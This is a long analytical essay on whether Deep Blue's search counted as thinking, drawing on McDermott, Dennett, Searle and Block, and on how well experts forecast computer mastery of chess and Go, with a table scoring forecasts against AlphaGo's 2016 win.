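
Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale like Gelernter, based much of his reply to the deflationists on the gap between what people's minds do and what they are aware of. His article, *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), appeared in a shorter version in the New York Times three days after the match. When people told him that grandmasters do not examine 200 million move sequences a second, he asked how they knew. They usually answered that grandmasters are not aware of doing so. But people are unaware of nearly everything that goes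 on in their minds, and McDermott called introspection "a lousy way to theorize about thinking".

McDermott gave the example of speech recognition, since people cannot tell by introspection how they recognise a word. Most speech recognition systems at the time used hidden Markov models, a statistical method for working out the most likely words behind a series of sounds. He expected his readers to find it silly to object that people cannot be doing anything similar because they have never heard of hidden Markov models and simply find the words familiar.

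McDermott argued that whatever method grandmasters use would look as blind as Deep Blue's search if a computer carried it out, though he did not believe that grandmasters search as Deep Blue did. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. People call it insight when the right one "just occurs" to the grandmaster, but they would call it mechanical if a computer made the same 10,000 comparisons in full view. McDermott argued that if the two methods are essentially the same and give the same results, then either both are intelligent or neither is.

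The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further in MIT Technology Review (2007), arguing that Kasparov's brain, so far as anyone knows, is itself a massively parallel search engine with excellent techniques for avoiding unlikely branches. In his view, saying that Kasparov uses insight only means that Kasparov does not understand how his good moves come to him. Dennett accepted that the two search trees had very different shapes, because Kasparov could ignore huge parts of the game tree that Deep Blue had to go through one line at a time, but he did not think this made their methods entirely different. He also argued that players, coaches and books had done much of Kasparov's analysis in advance, as Deep Blue's designers had for the machine.

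Dennett's argument is weaker than McDermott's because it infers too much from ignorance. If nobody knows how Kasparov's brain finds a move, there is no proof that it works differently from Deep Blue, but there is also no proof that it works similarly. Dennett also argued that neurons know nothing about chess, so any work they do must be brute force "of one sort or another". In that sense every physical process is brute force, so the phrase can no longer distinguish one player from another.

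One might still expect a player who understands a position to be able to give reasons for a move. McDermott thought that a log of Deep Blue's computations would make perfect sense to a chess master, and compared handing it over during the match to letting an opponent bug the hotel room where a player discusses strategy. But when Kasparov received the printouts after the match, he complained that they listed the lines the computer had considered but not why it chose one, according to Hoekenga. Murray Campbell of the IBM team could not always say either. In a remark quoted by the Washington Examiner, he said the search went through so many billions of possibilities that it was impossible to work out exactly why Deep Blue had made a particular move. Grandmasters do better than Deep Blue on this test, though they can sometimes say only that a move felt right.

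### Can blind steps add up to understanding?

McDermott thought the third step, that blind search is not understanding, rested on the fallacy that intelligent behaviour can come only from intelligent processes. Any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into smaller pieces of behaviour that are not themselves intelligent. Otherwise it explains one intelligent thing by another inside it. Each neuron in the brain performs only simple, unintelligent operations, so if blind steps rule out thought in Deep Blue, they also rule it out in Kasparov.

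This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Deep Blue's individual steps rule out understanding because each one is unintelligent. It does not show that the steps added up to understanding, since a whole made of unintelligent parts can also be unintelligent, as a toaster is.

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, believed that no amount of such steps would be enough. In the 1996 newspaper report, he said that human intelligence requires consciousness and asked, "Does the computer worry about its next move?" He dismissed chess as mathematically trivial because both players can see everything relevant, so every position has an optimal move and the game is solvable. He considered a machine that plays chess better than people no more important than a pocket calculator that adds better than they do.

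The point about solvability does little to support his argument. A game can be solvable in principle even when solving it is far beyond any machine, as it was for chess in 1997. Deep Blue had to estimate which move was best and could be wrong, unlike a calculator, which follows a procedure known to give the right answer. Go also has an optimal move in every position, so by this standard it is just as trivial as chess.

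Searle made a better argument in 1999, when he reviewed a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books. He imagined a man locked in a room who does not know how to play chess. People pass in symbols that mean nothing to the man, and he uses a rule book to choose which symbols to pass back. He does not know that the symbols stand for chess positions and moves, but the book is good enough that he wins. People outside conclude that he understands chess, but he does not. The man is doing what a computer does when it runs a chess program, so Searle concluded that no computer understands chess just by running one. Deep Blue's symbols could just as well have stood for baseball plays or dance steps.

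Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the man is only a small part of the system, like a computer's central processor. He argued that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rules and the vast number of notes the man would have to keep. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. Searle answered that the man doesn't understand because he cannot get from the symbols to what they mean, and that the whole system has no way to do this either.

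The example is persuasive partly because it seems small. If the man scored one position a minute without stopping, he would need about 44,000 years to examine as many positions as Deep Blue did in three minutes. It is hard to have reliable intuitions about such a system. Searle's point was that even billions of steps do not produce meaning, and he said he was not claiming that anyone could carry them out in practice. The two men disagree about whether a whole can understand what none of its parts understands, and the example does not settle that.

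Even if Searle is right that Deep Blue does not think, his argument does not support the complaint about brute force, because it applies to every computer program, however the program works. Searle said explicitly that it covers neural networks, since an ordinary symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that they can. On his view, a program that considered only 44 positions and picked its moves exactly as a grandmaster does would understand no more than Deep Blue did.

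Gelernter's case against Deep Blue also had little to do with search. He called it absurd to credit an object with a mind when it wants, fears and enjoys nothing. Dennett agreed that computers cannot be bored, embarrassed or anxious, but thought this showed only in decisions to offer or accept a draw or to resign. In the rest of the game, he wrote, the best computer chess was nearly indistinguishable from the best human chess. He asked those who denied that machines really play chess what would count as really playing it.

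### Block's lookup machine

Dennett's question suggests judging players by what they do. Some people judged Deep Blue this way after the second game of the 1997 match, when grandmasters said they would have taken it for a great human player. The *Washington Examiner* commentary concluded that Deep Blue had passed the Turing test for chess. In the ordinary Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

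Sixteen years before the match, the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, gave what is still the strongest case that behaviour is not enough to show intelligence. He imagined a machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test by looking up its answers. Programmers first write a sensible reply to every sentence the judge could begin with, then to everything the judge could say next, and so on until the hour is full. During the test, the machine finds the conversation so far in its memory and types the stored reply.

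Such a machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it there. In Block's chess example, Jones plays two grandmasters at once, Black against one and White against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the two are really playing each other. Jones seems to be a genius, but once people know how he does it, they stop taking his games as evidence of intelligence.

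Nobody could build the lookup machine. Block estimated that it might need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that this did not matter, because he was attacking a definition. If intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly, then an unintelligent machine with that capacity should be inconceivable, and Block argued that the lookup machine was a conceivable example.

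Deflationists need Block's conclusion that the process behind a performance matters, but it gives them only limited support, because he showed only that one kind of process is not intelligent. He did not argue that intelligence has to work as it does in people. If Martians behaved just as people do but their minds worked differently, he wrote, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent. IBM's list of differences between Kasparov and Deep Blue therefore proves little. A critic has to show that Deep Blue's process was as unintelligent as looking up an answer.

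For most of a game, Deep Blue worked out its moves after its opponent had played, usually in positions nobody had seen before. Its builders had not thought of those moves, and if they could have found them, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. The chess equivalent of Block's machine would instead be a table with a stored move for every position, and nobody could build either one.

Some parts of Deep Blue resembled Block's machine. Korf described the opening book as "simply a rote table of moves", and the endgame databases were tables too. The databases hardly mattered in 1997, but the book may have decided the match. In the last game Kasparov played his opening moves in the wrong order. According to the *Washington Examiner*, Deep Blue's opening book detected the mistake at once, and Kasparov resigned twelve moves later.

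Several people credited Deep Blue's play to its builders. Searle wrote that Kasparov's real opponent was a team of engineers and programmers. Jaron Lanier, in *Why the Deep Blues?*, likewise attributed the achievement to people rather than machines. Block's paper shows why this does not settle whether the machine was intelligent. He denied that a designed machine's intelligence always belongs to its designers. If they give it general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as a child's intelligence does not belong to its parents. Deep Blue falls in between. It had a powerful way of solving chess problems, but it did not learn as it played, and people had written most of its chess knowledge.

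Dennett suggested a way to exclude the lookup machine while still judging mostly by behaviour. Newell and Simon had remarked that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search, and under Dennett's amended definition, a system is intelligent if it responds sensibly and avoids such an explosion. Block pointed out that this concedes that the inner process matters. He also found the definition ambiguous, because some version of his lookup machine might qualify if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, while people might not qualify if it has to avoid the explosion completely. Deep Blue only postponed it, since the number of positions grows exponentially with depth even with alpha-beta pruning.

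Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that Block's example works. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, published sixteen years after his article on Deep Blue, McDermott (2013) imagined a program that models a human mind and a second program that automatically converts it into an enormous table. Nobody has to think up the replies, and the table does everything that the original did within the time limit. McDermott argued that anyone who grants mental states to the original should also grant them to the table, or at least should not dismiss the table as stupid simply because it is a table. His argument depends on the assumption that a computer model of the mind could have mental states, which Searle would reject.

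### The comparison with flight

Douglas Hofstadter, a computer scientist at Indiana University, had treated chess in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as a creative activity with the same unlimited room for excellence as music or literature. By February 1996, a decade of progress by computers had changed his mind. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said in the New York Times report. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but he now believed that a player could bypass deep thinking, just as an aircraft can fly without flapping its wings.

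McDermott used the same comparison a year later to defend Deep Blue. He wrote that saying it does not really think about chess is like saying that an airplane does not really fly because its wings do not flap. In a mailing-list exchange, *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI* (1997), the artificial intelligence researcher Larry Taylor likewise compared IBM's disclaimer to a claim that the Wright brothers had not achieved artificial flight because their plane was not much like a bird.

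Hofstadter and McDermott agree that aircraft fly without flapping, and they mostly agree about Deep Blue, but they apply the analogy differently. Hofstadter compares flying to playing good chess and flapping to thinking, so in his version the machine plays good chess without thinking. McDermott compares flying to thinking about chess and flapping to the way people do it, so in his version the machine thinks, but differently from people.

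They disagree about whether "thinking" means a result or a way of reaching it. People accept that flying means staying in the air, and everyone can see whether something does, so birds and aircraft both fly. There is no such agreement about thinking, so each man has to define it before he can apply the comparison with flight, and his conclusion follows from his definition.

Both answers have problems. If thinking is only a matter of results, it is hard to explain what is wrong with Block's lookup machine, which McDermott was unwilling to dismiss in his later paper. If thinking is a particular way of getting results, someone has to say which way, and Hofstadter did not for chess. He said that chess lacks the emotional depth of music and literature, which he thought require a soul. But he had once grouped chess with them, and changed his mind only when machines began to play it well. This is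 some reason to doubt his judgement, or anyone's, about which activities require thought.

### The objection from narrowness

McDermott did agree with the deflationists that Deep Blue was not really intelligent, because it could do only one thing. It could win a game of chess, but it could not recognise or pick up a chess piece, or discuss the game it had just won. He thought intelligence was mainly the ability to respond creatively to many kinds of situation. But by the end of his article he called Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent, because it knew a tremendous amount about a very small area.

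This objection is about the machine's narrowness, not how it chose its moves. It would apply to a program that found its moves exactly as Kasparov did and could do nothing else, but not to one that could talk, shop and play chess, even if it did all three by searching billions of possibilities.

People have often treated the two objections as one, a habit van Gelder traced to René Descartes. Descartes proposed two tests for telling a person from a machine built to imitate one. The first was whether it could reply sensibly to whatever people said to it. The second was whether it could do a wide range of things, since a machine can do only what its makers designed it for. Descartes thought that passing either test required reason, which he called a universal instrument, so failure was a sign that the machine was not reasoning at all. Deep Blue failed both, and deflationists concluded that it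 could only play chess because it did not really think, even when playing chess.

Van Gelder accepted that Deep Blue failed the tests but rejected the conclusion. He distinguished formal intelligence, which works in closed, well-defined domains such as chess, from common sense, which works where nobody can list the options or say in advance what will be relevant. Even the right answer to "How are you doing?" depends on who is asking, where and in what tone of voice. Deep Blue had a good deal of formal intelligence in one domain and no intelligence of any kind outside it. He expected computers to acquire common sense eventually, though not soon. McDermott and van Gelder agree on what Deep Blue could do, and differ mainly over whether skill in one small area counts as intelligence.

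Gelernter thought that technologists tended to confuse thinking with solving problems. People also think when they let their minds wander while looking out of the window, or when they dream, and much of this thinking consists of memories linked by emotion. A machine that solved every formal problem would still not think in these ways.

The objection from narrowness is easier to test, because anyone can see whether a machine is able to discuss its games, as Deep Blue was not. More success would not answer Searle, who wrote in 1999 that he was willing to assume computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted, but considered all of it irrelevant to whether they were conscious or understood anything. Gelernter thought computers could probably learn to fake any kind of human behaviour eventually, and might one day be better than people at nearly everything. Both men denied that Deep Blue had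 a mind, but neither gave any reason to expect computers to fail at other games.

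## The claim that Go needed human intuition, and the forecasts made from it

Feng-hsiung Hsu recalled in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that after Deep Blue's victory many people said its methods suited only one narrow problem. They pointed to Go, where the best programs could not yet handle a typical novice, and predicted that no program would ever challenge the best players.

The argument behind this prediction was that Go has too many legal moves for a program to search very far, and that no simple rule can score the positions it would reach. Strong players can judge those positions but cannot put their judgement into words, so programmers cannot write it into a program. A winning program would therefore need something like human intuition, and because nobody knew how to build that, such a program was a long way off.

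### Too many moves to search

Eleven weeks after Kasparov's defeat, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) made this argument to general readers. David Fotland, an engineer who had written The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest Go programs, told the newspaper that brute-force searching was "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and that a program would have to "play smart like a person".

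The article estimated how long a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need to look 14 moves ahead in Go, seven by each side. With 200 legal moves at every turn, the complete tree has 200¹⁴ lines. Pruning roughly halves the exponent, which leaves 200⁷, or about 10¹⁶ positions. At 200 million positions a second, that takes 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about a year and a half for a single move. (Marsland's formula for perfectly ordered alpha-beta has a second term of the same size, which brings the time to about four years.)

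The article called this a search of seven plies because it defined a ply as one player's move and the reply. Two weeks later the newspaper printed a correction giving the usual meaning, a single move. The correction doesn't change the estimate, which was calculated from 14 individual moves. But a reader who applied the corrected definition to "seven plies" would think the search covered only seven single moves, which would take about eight seconds with perfect ordering.

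Searching Go to 12 plies, roughly Deep Blue's full-width depth in chess, means examining about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ positions, which would take a machine as fast as Deep Blue about a week.

A week per move is still far too slow for a real game. However, a computer 3,600 times faster could do the same search in three minutes, and if speeds doubled every two years, such a computer would exist in about 24 years. The number of moves in Go was a good reason to expect a delay of decades, but not of a century.

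### Positions that no simple rule can score

The other problem in the article was that, even after finishing such a search, the program would have had no good way to tell which final position was best, and faster machines would not have solved that.

Hans Berliner, an expert on computer chess at Carnegie Mellon University, said that the loss of one pawn can decide a game between world-class chess players perhaps 99% of the time, so a program can learn a great deal by counting pieces. But in Go, he said, a player can lose a whole battle at the edge of the board and still win elsewhere.

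Counting territory does not help much either, because it depends on which groups of stones are alive, meaning that the opponent cannot capture them. This is sometimes obvious, but it often depends on a single stone. A player who seems to be losing may surround a large group of the opponent's stones with one move and capture it.

Some experts considered evaluating positions a bigger problem than the number of moves. Schaeffer and colleagues still held this view in 2014, and thought it might be impossible for a program to master Go by searching and evaluating in the traditional way. They recommended Monte Carlo tree search instead.

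### Judgement that experts cannot explain

Strong Go players can often see at a glance whether a group is alive. John McCarthy told Hafner (2002), for *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future*, that good players could recognise a good move but could not explain why it was good or how they knew. David Levy, the international master who had beaten Cray Blitz in 1984, was pessimistic about computer Go for the same reason. He said experts would say that one side had "better shape", a term other strong players understood but nobody could define or measure for a programmer.

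Programmers had tried to write this knowledge down anyway. Fotland's program recognised some 1,100 patterns of stones, each with a series of suggested moves, and contained about 200 broader strategic ideas, such as attacking a weak group. It used them to narrow some 200 legal moves to five or ten. This made it a type B program in Shannon's terms. The newspaper reported that a person of reasonable intelligence could have beaten it after a few months of practice.

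David Mechner, a neuroscience student and top-ranked amateur who was working on a Go program, said people were very good at handling fuzzy concepts. A player can see that several stones might end up connected, but it is hard to tell a computer what "might" means here.

Many people concluded that progress in Go would require a better understanding of the mind. Danny Hillis, a computer designer, told Hafner that chess had been the fruit fly for studying logic and that Go might be the one for studying intuition. In 1997 The New York Times had written that a computer's victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming "as good as the real thing".

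### The premise that failed

Much of this argument was correct. AlphaGo did not search every line in Go, and its builders did not find a simple formula for scoring positions or get masters to explain good shape. The mistake was to assume that someone must put a judgement into words before a machine can have it. AlphaGo's programmers instead trained neural networks on positions from human games and on games the program played against itself.

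Levy stated the mistaken premise most clearly in *The Games Computers Play*, an article written for HuffPost UK in February 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui. He admitted his error ("Well, I was wrong") and explained that he had been telling people computers would not reach world champion level until about 2035 because he doubted that programmers could make rapid progress if they could not extract information from the minds of experts.

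Levy said he had failed to take into account that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, would decide to work on Go. That explains why progress came when it did, but it does not identify the flaw in his reasoning. If a program could acquire judgement only from experts' explanations, a talented team would have had the same difficulty as everyone else. Levy came closer to the real reason further on, by describing how AlphaGo had generalised from master games.

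People had reasons to doubt the premise long before 2016. One was McDermott's 1997 example of speech recognition, which statistical systems could already do fairly well even though nobody could explain the skill.

Reiss, a computer scientist in London who worked on Go full time, told Hafner in 2002 that he had an idea for a program that would learn by analysing professional games. He had not pursued it because it would have taken too much time away from updating his existing program. By October 2007 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone was using predictions of professional moves to narrow its search, as he mentioned in the mailing-list discussion *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go* (Shriver, 2007).

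The argument concluded that a winning program would need something like intuition and that such a program was far off. The premise proved false, but this undermines only the second conclusion. Someone can still say that Go requires intuition and that AlphaGo had acquired some, as Lee Sedol began to suspect the day before their match.

### Forecasts for chess

Experts had been forecasting the progress of computer chess for four decades before Deep Blue won. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. According to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he based his prediction on recent achievements and the speed of research. At the time, one computer played checkers fairly well, and several others could play chess at a basic level.

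Simon's prediction about chess was wrong by 30 years. When the philosopher William Rapaport asked him by email in 1998 for its source, Simon still called it and three related predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology", and said that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He was presumably judging them by their direction rather than their dates.

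Levy did better when he bet against the optimists about chess. In August 1968, he beat McCarthy in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh, and McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years (Levy and Newborn 1982, *The Levy Bet*). Levy, then the Scottish champion, bet him £500 that none would, and Donald Michie, another artificial intelligence researcher, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet. Levy won in 1978 by beating the program CHESS 4.7 in Toronto, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*.

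Levy's next forecast is harder to score, because his record was probably less consistent than he remembered. In 2016 he recalled naming 1997 as the first year in which a program would win a match against a reigning world champion, in an article called "When will brute force programs beat Kasparov?". Chessprogramming wiki dates that article to 1986. But a chess newsgroup thread, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps, 1993), gives different dates in its summary of a book by Levy and Monty Newborn. In 1986 Levy extended a graph of programs' ratings from 1967 to 1985, and the extended graph reached world champion level in 1994. Three years later he said in a poll that he expected programs to reach that level in 2014.

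That poll surveyed 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 world computer chess championship. The average forecast was 2005, excluding anyone who said it would never happen, and the median seems to have been about 2000. Hsu, whose team would build Deep Blue, said 1994.

Robert Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz, answered 2000 in the poll, but by 1993 he suspected that it might take until sometime between 2010 and 2020. He wrote in the same thread that he had spent a couple of years on the problem of an isolated passed pawn, which has no enemy pawn to stop it and no pawn of its own side to support it. Hyatt could usually tell from the position whether such a pawn would win or lose the game, but his program could not search far enough to find out. He thought computers already searched deeply enough and that their limited chess knowledge would hold them back.

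Hyatt's argument about chess is much like the later one about Go. He was right that knowledge mattered, but he greatly overestimated how long it would take to supply enough of it.

After Kasparov won the first match in 1996, McDermott told his students that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans. In May 1997 he admitted that he and many others had been wrong.

### Forecasts for Go

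The best-known forecast about Go comes from the 1997 newspaper article. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a fan of the game, said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". His reason was that a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat every existing program within a few months. That was a fair description of how weak the programs were, but it was not evidence of how quickly they would improve.

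When the chess software company ChessBase reprinted Hafner's article in August 2002, its staff commented that work on Go might lead to breakthroughs in simulating intuition. They thought it far more likely that "a number-crunching brute force solution" would come first, as it had in chess.

Whether ChessBase's forecast was right depends on what its staff meant by "brute force". AlphaGo searched a great deal, but it also relied on learned pattern recognition, which ChessBase had considered the less likely route. Elsewhere in the comments, the staff wrote that computers always use brute force computation. If every program counts as brute force, the forecast would have been right whatever kind of program won.

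Hsu made a much more specific forecast in 2007, that someone could build a world-champion-strength Go machine within ten years using essentially the same method as Deep Blue. He wrote that leading Go programmers belittled brute force, just as chess experts had 40 years earlier. Deep Blue's evaluation function was probably no better than a middling amateur at grading a single position, but the machine had beaten Kasparov by grading 200 million positions a second.

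Hsu first dealt with the number of moves. Alpha-beta pruning leaves the equivalent of about 14 moves per turn in Go. Hsu proposed adding null-move pruning, in which the program simulates one side passing, so that the opponent moves twice in a row. If that side's position is still good after a shallower search, the program stops examining the line. According to Hsu, the two methods together leave about the fourth root of the number of legal moves, or fewer than four per turn. A machine no faster than Deep Blue could then search Go 12 plies deep.

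The computer would still have to judge the positions it reached. Hsu estimated that deciding whether one group of stones lives or dies requires searching between 1,000 and a million positions. A board often has more than ten such groups, and because they affect one another, the total could become astronomical. He hoped to avoid this by storing the result of each local fight and reusing it until something nearby changed. Judging a whole position might then require searching no more than a million positions.

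Hsu expected faster hardware to make this possible. He estimated that a modern chip could be 100 times as fast as all of Deep Blue, that 480 such chips working together would give another factor of 100, and that ten years of progress would give a third factor of 100. A machine a million times faster than Deep Blue could examine a million positions for each evaluation.

Go programmers on the mailing list found weaknesses in the plan. Magnus Persson had tried null-move pruning in his program, which then searched deeper but did not seem to play better. Null-move pruning consistently made the program weaker in Erik van der Werf's experiments. Coulom explained that the shallower search used in null-move pruning misses long-term threats, which an evaluation function may not detect either.

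Hsu was right about the timing, since AlphaGo beat Lee eight and a half years later, but wrong about the method. He also had a hunch that Monte Carlo techniques would not play a significant part on the full-sized board, but AlphaGo used them.

Other forecasters extended a trend. Hearn, in *How long until a computer beats a pro*, started from an August 2008 game in which the program MoGo, given a handicap of nine extra stones on the board at the start, beat the professional Myungwan Kim. One of MoGo's programmers had said that doubling its computing power let it win 63% of games against its old self. Hearn took each doubling to be worth half a stone, so a full stone required four times the power, or about four years of hardware progress. Kim thought a game with an eight-stone handicap would have been hard, and eight stones at four years each gave a forecast of 32 years.

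Hearn pointed out that this assumed no improvement in the software, and he felt intuitively that ten years was more reasonable. According to *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, the software did improve, with the program Zen rising from first *dan* in 2009 to fifth *dan* in 2012 on the Go server KGS. These are amateur grades, each worth roughly one handicap stone, so Zen gained more than a stone a year instead of one every four years.

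In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in playing strength and concluded that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that programs were gaining about one *dan* a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if that rate continued.

The two men may have disagreed partly about how much the programs still had to improve. Go has nine professional grades above the amateur ones, but Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, notes that the top grades seem closer together than the lower ones. A forecaster who counts each professional grade as large a step as an amateur one will therefore predict too late a date.

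| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chess** | | | | |
| 1957 | Simon | World champion within ten years | Recent results and speed of research | 30 years too early |
| 1968 | Levy | No program would beat him by 1978 | His strength compared with programs of the time | Right |
| 1986 | Levy | 1994 from his graph, 1997 as he recalled | Trend in ratings | Three years too early, or exactly right |
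| 1989 | Poll of 43 people | 2005 on average | Individual judgement | Eight years too late |
| 1993 | Hyatt | 2010 to 2020 | Chess knowledge that programs lacked | 13 to 23 years too late |
| 1996 | McDermott | Not for many years | Given after Kasparov's first win | Wrong the next year |
| **Go** | | | | |
| 1997 | Hut | A hundred years or more | Weakness of existing programs | It took 19 years |
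| After 1994 | Levy | About 2035 | Experts could not explain their judgement | 19 years too late |
| 2002 | ChessBase | Brute force before intuition, no date | History of chess programs | AlphaGo combined search with learned judgement |
| 2007 | Hsu | Within ten years, by brute force | Pruning and faster hardware | Right date, wrong method |
| 2008 | Hearn | 32 years to professional level | Trend in hardware alone | More than 20 years too late |
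| 2011 | Yamashita | Four years | Trend in playing strength | One year too early |
| 2014 | Coulom | About ten years | Judgement of a leading Go programmer | Eight years too late |
| 2014 | Bostrom | About ten years | Trend in playing strength | Eight years too late |
| 2015 | Bowling | Five years at most | Judgement of an expert on game programs | Right |

This report measures the Go forecasts against the date of Lee's defeat, March 2016. Ke Jie was the top-ranked player at the time, and AlphaGo did not beat him until May 2017. If the later date were used, Yamashita's forecast would be off by two years instead of one, but Hsu's and Bowling's would still be right.

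### Between Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

DeepMind announced Fan Hui's defeat on 27 January 2016, six weeks before the match with Lee. People who had relied on the claim that Go needed human intuition now knew that a program could beat a professional, but many still expected Lee to win.

Jonathan Schaeffer, who had led the work on the checkers program Chinook, told Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that he would bet on the human. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy that had very quickly learned to play very good Go but had little experience. He said computers had begun beating chess grandmasters regularly in 1989 and had needed eight more years to beat the world champion. He thought AlphaGo might do the same in Go within a year or two, and it did so five months after its games against Fan.

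Fotland called the advance "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. He expected Lee Sedol to win but to be shocked by the program's strength. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance.

In *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, Conn (2016) interviewed artificial intelligence researchers who were more cautious about human prospects. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, noted that Lee was considerably stronger than Fan. But because Fan had not won a single game, Russell could not confidently predict that humans would stay ahead much longer. Bart Selman thought superhuman play was quite likely within reach. On the eve of the match, forecasters on Good Judgment Open and Metaculus put AlphaGo's chances of winning at about 65%.

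Lee Sedol was much more confident. On 22 February he predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, according to Youkyung Lee's *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*. Judging from the October games, he thought AlphaGo was slightly weaker than he was and had not had enough time to improve. He said that in a year or two the result would be really hard to guess.

On 8 March, the day before the first game, Lee was less sure. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo* reported him saying that it still seemed hard for artificial intelligence to match human intuition. But after hearing an explanation of AlphaGo's algorithm, he thought it might have acquired some intuition, and he no longer expected to win every game. He told The Korea Times (2016) that he might lose a game if he made a human mistake. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, the score Lee had predicted in his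 own favour in February.

Lee had seen only games that were five months old, and he underestimated how much a program could improve in that time. Miles Brundage, who studied how to forecast progress in artificial intelligence, tried to allow for this improvement in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), published the day before the match. He used DeepMind's tests of how AlphaGo's rating rose with the number of processors, in which the program had two seconds per move. He extended the trend to the equivalent of about five minutes and arrived at a rating of around 3500, roughly Lee's level.

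This calculation left out any improvement to the program itself. Hassabis had said his team was working to improve it in every way it could, and DeepMind had hired Fan Hui to help. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning.

### Did experts think Go was a decade away?

News reports about AlphaGo, including those by AFP (Le Roux 2016, *Game over?*) and the Associated Press, often said that experts had expected this result to take another ten years. Some well-informed people had thought so. Toby Manning of the British Go Association, who refereed Fan's match, said players had expected to wait another ten years or so. Park Chi-moon, vice president of the Korean Baduk Association, called Fan's defeat "truly shocking", and the Associated Press reported that the Go community had expected to wait a few generations.

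Brundage objected that he knew of no rigorous effort to find out what experts thought. In his view, reports of a general expectation rested on cherry-picked, unscientific polls. Coulom had told *Wired* magazine that it would take about a decade, but others disagreed at the time. At a conference in 2015, Brundage had asked Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, and Bowling gave it five years at most. At a gathering of game-program experts around the same time, people generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

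Brundage was right that nobody could speak for experts in general. The 1989 poll on chess shows why a survey would have helped. Its answers ranged from 1994 to "never", so a reporter could have found an expert to support almost any date. The average was eight years too late, an error about as large as that of the "decade" forecast for Go.

But Brundage's evidence that experts disagreed is itself a small selection. He cited Bowling and Yamashita, whose forecasts were nearly right, and such forecasts are easier to remember afterwards. He also acknowledged that progress slowed after 2011, so Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had repeated the calculation around 2015. Brundage doubted that any extrapolation of the trend would have suggested ten years or more, but Bostrom's extrapolation had suggested about ten only two years before the match.

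It is therefore too strong to say that experts thought Go was a decade away, but that opinion was common and respectable as late as 2014. Evidence against it was accumulating by the end of that year. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey had trained a neural network on professional games, and it beat GNU Go, an established program, in 86% of games without using any search. That December, MIT Technology Review ran a headline saying that neural networks looked set to thrash the best human players.

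### Trends compared with requirements

Forecasters who extended a trend in playing strength were more accurate than those who reasoned from what the game was supposed to require. Levy's forecast from a graph of the trend in chess was three years early, and the two trend forecasts for Go were one year early and eight years late. Hyatt, who reasoned from the chess knowledge that programs lacked, was at least 13 years late, and Levy was 19 years late when he reasoned from what Go experts could not explain. Hut's forecast had a larger error than any of these.

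These cases are too few to give a reliable measure of either forecasting method, but the choice of trend matters a great deal. Hearn's forecast missed by more than 20 years because he extended only the growth in computing power. A program's rating rises for any reason that makes it win more often, including new techniques the forecaster has never heard of, so extending the trend in ratings has an advantage when nobody knows which technique will succeed. Yamashita did not need to foresee how programmers would give a machine good judgement to come within a year of the right date.

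A forecast based on the abilities a program needs depends on correctly identifying the ways it could acquire them. Levy could think of only one way for a program to acquire a master's judgement, and he was right that this way was slow. Correctly identifying the ways would still not show how long they would take. The Go players and programmers who said that a winning program needed intuition gave no method for calculating how long intuition would take to build, and their estimates ranged from decades to a century or more.

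Hsu also reasoned from what Go required, but he broke the problem into quantities, such as the number of positions needed to settle one local fight, and estimated when hardware could handle them. His date was good, although a different design won. This may have been partly luck, since programmers who had tried null-move pruning in Go had found that it did not help.

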